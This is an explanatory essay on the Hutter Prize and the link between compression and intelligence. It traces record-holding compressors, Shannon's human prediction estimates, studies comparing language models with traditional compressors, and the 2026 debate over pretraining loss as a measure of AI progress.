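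Bowery (2023), in *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!*, defended the award against the complaint that Kumar's work was "mere" optimisation. He cited Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery*, on how existing chips bias AI research, and thought Kumar's work on general-purpose hardware might help point towards future chip designs. A faster program can also run more or larger models within the contest's time limit. Both of Orav's awards followed within fifteen months of Kumar's. But an engineer can make a program faster without improving its predictions, so a record gained this way is weak evidence of intelligence.

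Orav's first winning program, *fx-cmix*, mainly added ways to model the structure of a page. Its notes list new contexts for brackets, quotations, tables, columns, lists, templates and links. A model that tracks which column of a table it is in can use the entry directly above to predict the current one, even though in a wide table that entry may be thousands of characters back.

Orav and Knoll added some grammar in fx2-cmix. The program strips endings from words so that related forms share statistics, and it recognises word types such as articles, conjunctions and prepositions. It keeps four separate records of recent words. One resets at the end of each sentence. Another resets at each paragraph and leaves out words such as "the" and "and", so from "the king and the" it keeps only "king", which is a better clue to the next noun than "and the". Orav and Knoll report that recognising the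 new word types brought large improvements. These features use knowledge of English rather than of Wikipedia's layout, though people wrote the rules into the program. The same notes also list special handling for Wikipedia's internal links, mathematical formulas and HTML codes.

Fraser suspects that deeper understanding does not improve compression enough to be worthwhile within these limits. He argues that modeling how an argument develops over several paragraphs, for example, would make the program more complex without saving enough bits to justify it. This is plausible for a 1 GB file. A rule that saves one byte in each of 200,000 articles reduces the total size even if it adds 50,000 bytes of code to both programs, but a fact that helps in only three articles almost never does, unless the program can learn it from the file.

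### Records without the prize's limits

Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark ranks programs on the same file, but it sets no limits on time or hardware and offers no prize money. Its totals include the compressed text and a zipped decompressor but not the compressor, so it lists fx2-cmix at 110,351,665 bytes, about 441,000 fewer than the prize total. The widely used program gzip needs 322.6 million bytes.

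In Mahoney's ranking of 25 March 2026, nncp v3.2 ranked first with 107,261,318 bytes. The French programmer Fabrice Bellard built nncp around a Transformer, the type of neural network used in today's large language models. It starts untrained and learns from the data in sequence. The second-place program, cmix v21, reached 108,244,767 bytes and needed 31 GB of memory and about a week to compress the file.

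Tommy He's tufazip reduced the total to 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per character. It stores a smaller Transformer of 34 million parameters as its starting model, using only about one bit per parameter. At the start, tufazip copies that network's two trained layers several times to fill the twelve layers of the full network. The twelve layers then learn separately as the program works through the file. The total is 4.5% below the benchmark's figure for fx2-cmix, but tufazip needs about a week on two GPUs, while fx2-cmix needs two or three days on one processor core.

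Tufazip took second place when He submitted it on 7 September 2026, so another program had already beaten both it and nncp. By 21 November, Downing had reported that a dozen hybrid compressors, none relying on a neural network alone, could beat tufazip's score. The leader in December 2026 is therefore almost certainly a hybrid with a total below 105,388,353 bytes. The hybrids' success suggests that hand-designed contexts still capture patterns that a Transformer doesn't learn from only 1 GB of text. These contexts would probably help less if the Transformer had much more text.

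In June 2026, the Hutter Prize page listed no award after fx2-cmix. Cmix-obias, submitted that August, extends Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex, which builds on fx2-cmix. The notes to cmix-obias describe fifteen optimisations that made the program 76% faster, and its author used the time saved to run a larger LSTM. Hutter does not appear to have announced an award for cmix-lex or cmix-obias by early December, so fx2-cmix still holds the official record.

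### Comparison with human readers

Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 how predictable English is to people. He showed readers a passage up to some point and asked them to guess the next letter until they got it right, then go on to the one after. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that took $i$ guesses, the number of bits per letter, $H$, lies between two limits:

$$\sum_{i} i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$$

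If a reader guessed 80% of letters at the first attempt and the rest at the second, Shannon's lower and upper limits would be 0.40 and 0.72 bits per letter. The limits differ because the number of guesses shows how the reader ranked the letters, but not how confident the reader was. For readers who could see the previous 100 letters, the limits were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

The contest's programs got below the upper limit on enwik8 in 2009, and every record on enwik9 is below it. Reaching the lower limit on enwik9 would mean cutting the total to 75 million bytes, about a third less than the current record.

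The easy markup in enwik9 cannot explain how the programs got below the upper limit of 1.3 bits per character. Hutter estimates that about 75% of the file is clean text. Even if everything else took no bits to encode, the clean text would take at most $0.886/0.75 = 1.18$ bits per character. But the markup leaves wide uncertainty about where the programs stand between the two limits. The clean text would take 1.05 bits per character if the other material took 0.4, and 0.68 if it took 1.5.

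The comparison has other problems. Shannon used an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, while enwik9 also has capitals, digits, punctuation and foreign scripts, which generally make it harder to predict. But his readers saw only 100 letters, while a compressor can use hundreds of millions of characters and store rare phrases exactly. His readers also had years of reading experience, whereas the prize programs start with little more than a word list and some rules.

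*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) shows how much training on other text beforehand helps a compression program. The program, also called Nacrith, combines context mixing with a small pretrained language model. It compresses enwik8 to 0.94 bits per character, compared with 1.22 for the last prize winner on that file. The 0.94 figure excludes about 500 MB of model weights, five times the size of enwik8. Memorised text does not seem to explain the result, because Nacrith needed only 0.72 bits per character on a document published after the model's training ended.

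The upper limit is a weak test of human-level prediction, since it is the worst performance consistent with the readers' guesses. fx2-cmix passes it, but the program only compresses and restores one file, which nobody would call general ability. A defender of Hutter's claim can answer that the last few tenths of a bit matter most. A gap of 0.3 bits per character adds up to 30 bits over a sentence of 100 characters, so the better model gives the sentence about a billion times the probability. Closing that gap could require much of what people mean by understanding. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the contest's record so far cannot confirm the claim, because no winning program has closed the gap.

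### Influence on mainstream AI

Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, wrote that the winners had "predicted the next token" since 2006, many years before it became popular. They had, but readers in Shannon's 1951 study had done much the same with letters, and researchers were already training neural networks to predict the next word before the prize began.

Some ideas have moved from compression to machine learning. Knoll's 2011 master's thesis, supervised by the AI researcher Nando de Freitas, examined PAQ8 as a machine-learning method, and Joel Veness and colleagues at DeepMind later generalised PAQ's mixer into a type of network called a gated linear network. But both started from PAQ's mixing method, which is older than the prize. The more visible borrowing has been from machine learning to compression. The LSTM in cmix, the Transformers in nncp and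 tufazip, and the language model that sorted the articles for fx2-cmix all use methods that researchers developed outside the contest.

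## The claim's return with large language models

Hutter's claim came back because large language models learn by doing what a compressor does. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average code length per token. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) calculates this loss with natural logarithms, as AI companies usually do, instead of in bits. The choice of unit doesn't affect which model does better.

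In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as "training a compressor" and most other techniques as ways of using the intelligence it produces. The GPT-4.5 team thought of its work in the same way, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. The article describes Solomonoff induction as finding the shortest program that reproduces the data, the same simplification that Slashdot published in 2006.

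### Sutskever's argument about shared structure

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known version of the argument in an August 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, where he tried to explain why unsupervised learning works. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, and a theorem guarantees that a model that fits enough examples will do well on new ones from the same source. A language model gets no such answers. It learns to predict text, but its users want it to do other things, and no comparable theorem guarantees that learning to predict text will help with them.

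Sutskever's answer was to imagine a very good compressor working on two datasets, $X$ and $Y$, joined into one file. It will use any pattern in $X$ that also occurs in $Y$, so the joint file should be no longer than the two separate files together, apart from a small overhead. With $C$ for compressed length, the saving is

$$C(X)+C(Y)-C(XY)$$

Suppose $X$ is a large collection of ordinary text and $Y$ is a set of exam questions with answers. If they compress to 40 MB and 2 MB separately but to 41.2 MB together, the 0.8 MB saved measures the information they share. A compressor that failed to use some of that information would produce a longer file, so minimizing the length favors compressors that use everything in $X$ that is relevant to $Y$.

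The ideal compressor here is the shortest program in Kolmogorov's sense. Sutskever treated a large neural network as a practical substitute, because training searches through the programs the network can represent. This step is an analogy, since nobody has shown that training finds anything close to the shortest program. He acknowledged that the theory does not explain why simple classifiers work so well on a network's internal representations.

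The argument gives a good reason to expect predicting unlabelled text to help with other tasks, but it does not define intelligence. If $Y$ is a list of coin flips, even a perfect compressor saves no bits, and the formula does not include goals or actions.

### Images, sound and scrambled text

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, tested how far learning from text carries over to other data. They connected language models to an arithmetic coder and compressed 1 GB each of Wikipedia (enwik9), greyscale image patches and recorded speech. One of the models was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained on websites, books and code. The models processed 2,048 bytes at a time, with their weights fixed.

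The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG is a standard format for images and FLAC for sound. The 3.2-million-parameter Transformer was trained only on enwik8.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, model size included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
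| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The abstract says the largest model compresses images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%, each 4.6 points lower than in the detailed results. By either set of figures, it compresses images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The small Transformer more than doubled the size of both, so a network that predicts text well doesn't necessarily predict other data well. Chinchilla apparently learned the more general skill of picking up a pattern from the start of a passage and continuing it, because it was trained on a wider range of text.

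The largest model's weights take up 140 GB. It beats PNG by 10.5 percentage points, so it would have to compress about 1.3 TB of similar images before the saving over PNG matched the size of the weights. Its Wikipedia result is also less convincing because Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, and the model may have memorised parts of the file. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the image and speech results.

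Later work makes the speech result look less general. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied the same method to music, birdsong and speech, using models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and FLAC compressed the audio more in nearly all cases. On 8-bit recordings of birds, FLAC made the files about six times smaller and the language model about four times. The language model beat FLAC most clearly on a set of short speech recordings. The larger model was often worse than the smaller one. These results suggest that speech was a favourable choice, but they don't refute Delétang and colleagues' result, because both models were smaller than the largest Chinchilla model.

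Text can also be unfamiliar to a language model. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (Haddadi and Teahan, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on files of about 100 MB in eight languages. The model's compressed files were on average 23% larger than the best traditional program's for English and 85% larger for the other languages. It compressed Hindi text to 32% of its original size, while the traditional program LZMA compressed it to 9%.

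They also scrambled enwik8 in two ways. Swapping words around made the language model's file 26% larger and the traditional programs' files 7% to 15% larger. Replacing each letter with another throughout the text made no difference to the traditional programs, but the language model's file more than doubled, growing by about 37 MB. An ideal compressor's file would barely grow, because it could compress the original text and add a table showing which letter replaced which. With one byte for each capital and small letter, the table takes 52 bytes. The model's skill therefore depends heavily on familiar words, and it did not find the simple rule that would have recovered the original text.

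The comparison with traditional programs is less reliable than the comparison between files. Haddadi and Teahan reduced the model's weights to four bits each and encoded only the rank of each correct token in the model's list of predictions, which discards the probabilities the model assigned. Roberto Tacconelli's Nacrith keeps the probabilities and compresses enwik8 to 0.94 bits per character with 135 million parameters. Tacconelli reports that FineZip, whose method Haddadi and Teahan followed, reaches 1.02 with a model 60 times larger. A compression rate can therefore depend as much on the engineering around a model as on how well the model predicts text.

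With its weights included, Nacrith would need about 41 bits per character, five times as many as the uncompressed file. Leaving the weights out is reasonable for a tool people use every day, because one model can serve any number of files, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how short a complete description of enwik8 can be.

### Compression and test scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether better compressors are more capable, which none of the experiments above did. They used 31 public models and 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of recent text, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The text came from general web pages for knowledge, mostly Python code for coding, and research papers for mathematics.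 They measured each model's bits per character on this text, with the same context limit for every model, and compared the results with its average benchmark score.

The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area. It is negative because scores tended to rise as the number of bits fell. At −1, every model would lie exactly on a line. A model's average score typically differed from the line's prediction by about three percentage points. The result is impressive because the models came from different organisations and differed in design, training data and vocabulary.

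Huang and colleagues explicitly use "intelligence" in the title to mean the average benchmark score. Their own checks show that the relationship between compression and these scores, which they call "a universal principle", holds only under certain conditions. The correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had probably seen test questions during training. They also included only well-trained models, since the scores of weak ones are mostly noise. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) later tested more programming languages and tasks and found that the relationship was logarithmic rather than linear.

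A correlation across models also does not show what causes what. Developers who spend more on computation and data usually get both lower loss and higher scores, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. A better test is a program that compresses well but comes from a different tradition, such as fx2-cmix, the Hutter Prize record holder. It reduces enwik9 to 11.1% of its size, counting the program itself, while the billion-parameter Chinchilla reaches 11.3%, not counting its weights. If the compression rate on this file measured intelligence, the two would be about equally intelligent, but nobody would expect fx2-cmix to answer trivia questions.

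Defenders can reasonably reply that the two programs face different tasks. By the end of the file, fx2-cmix has learned from nearly a billion characters of it, while Chinchilla sees 2,048 bytes at a time. Tacconelli's figures show how much file length matters. Cmix, a close relative of fx2-cmix, needs about 0.86 bits per character on enwik9 but 1.63 on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which is only 152 kB long. Nacrith needs 0.92 on *Alice*, although its training data may well have included the book. The correlation Huang and colleagues found concerns how well a model that has finished learning predicts short stretches of new text. It gives no direct support to the Hutter Prize as a test of intelligence, because the prize measures how well a program learns one long file from almost nothing.

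### Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Each company would set limits based partly on loss, and would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. As a first step, OpenAI published the log-perplexity (cross-entropy loss) of its own base models, which have only been through pretraining. It measured this on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

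overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A drop from 0.99 to 0.76 would make the compressed code 23% shorter, if the models divide it into tokens in the same way. It also means that the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

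In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. If Hutter's claim is true, this is a sudden acceleration in intelligence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, warns in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The held-out dataset is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The acceleration is probably real, but it is harder to say what a given drop in loss means for a model's abilities. Mowshowitz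 quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Researchers matched the groundbreaking mathematics to a loss of 0.76 only after they had seen it.

### What later training adds

After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems. In reinforcement learning the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage at all. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his figures, with ability measured on an index called AECI:

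| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in ability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons are the clearest evidence against equating compression with intelligence, because ability rose a lot while compression hardly changed.

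The models o1 and o3 write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI states that this does not reduce a model's perplexity. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. By then developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the timing doesn't show how much each of the three contributed. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, the company's progress in that time came almost entirely from later training and reasoning.

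The mismatch reversed in 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but two broad indices of ability stayed on their earlier trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so better prediction does not improve performance at a fixed rate.

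Kaplan's figures describe base models and do not measure how well the finished o3 would compress text. It would probably do worse than its base model. Huang and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models because these no longer predict arbitrary text, only questions and answers in a set format. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also supports this expectation. It found that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that later training made the match noticeably worse.

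A more useful model can be a worse compressor, as with Mahoney's machine that always gives the most likely answer. Suppose people phrase an answer in four equally common ways. A base model that gives each a probability of 25% needs two bits to encode whichever one appears. Further training might teach the model to prefer the clearest phrasing, so that it gives that one 97% and the others 1% each. It would then need about five bits on average to encode the phrasing people used, even though its own answers had improved.

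Pachocki's word "harnessing" suggests one reply, that later training only brings out intelligence already present in the compressor. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Every model in the table did start as a good compressor, and a poor one might have gained much less from the same training. But 22 points is a lot to attribute to access. If two systems contain the same knowledge and only one can use it to solve a problem, most people would call that one more intelligent, and so would Hutter, who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

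The problem could also lie in how compression is measured. Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on running time, so an ideal compressor could compute for a week before predicting the next line of a proof. The usual loss test allows a model one quick pass per token, and perhaps a test that allowed more computation would rank o3 above GPT-4o. This is a fair defence of Hutter's theory, but it doesn't support using ordinary pretraining loss as a measure of intelligence.

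Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit because companies that could not lower their loss any further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

### Solving puzzles by compressing them

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) offers better evidence for Hutter's side than any correlation, because the program it describes gets its answers to the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 directly from compression. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid.

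Their program, CompressARC, starts each puzzle with a random network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone. It adjusts the network to make the total description of the puzzle as short as possible, counting both the information in the network and the corrections needed to reproduce the visible grids. A rule that explains all the pairs takes less space than a list of their coloured squares, so shortening the description favours finding the rule. The network also generates a grid for the missing answer, which becomes the program's solution.

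CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a competition that gave Liao and Gu third place in its paper awards. Neither memorised text nor a large training budget can explain this result. But the program failed on most of the puzzles, and some of its success comes from symmetries that its designers built into the network, such as treating all colours alike. Liao and Gu describe minimising description length as another feasible way to produce intelligence, alongside pretraining, which is a more modest claim than that compression and intelligence are equivalent.
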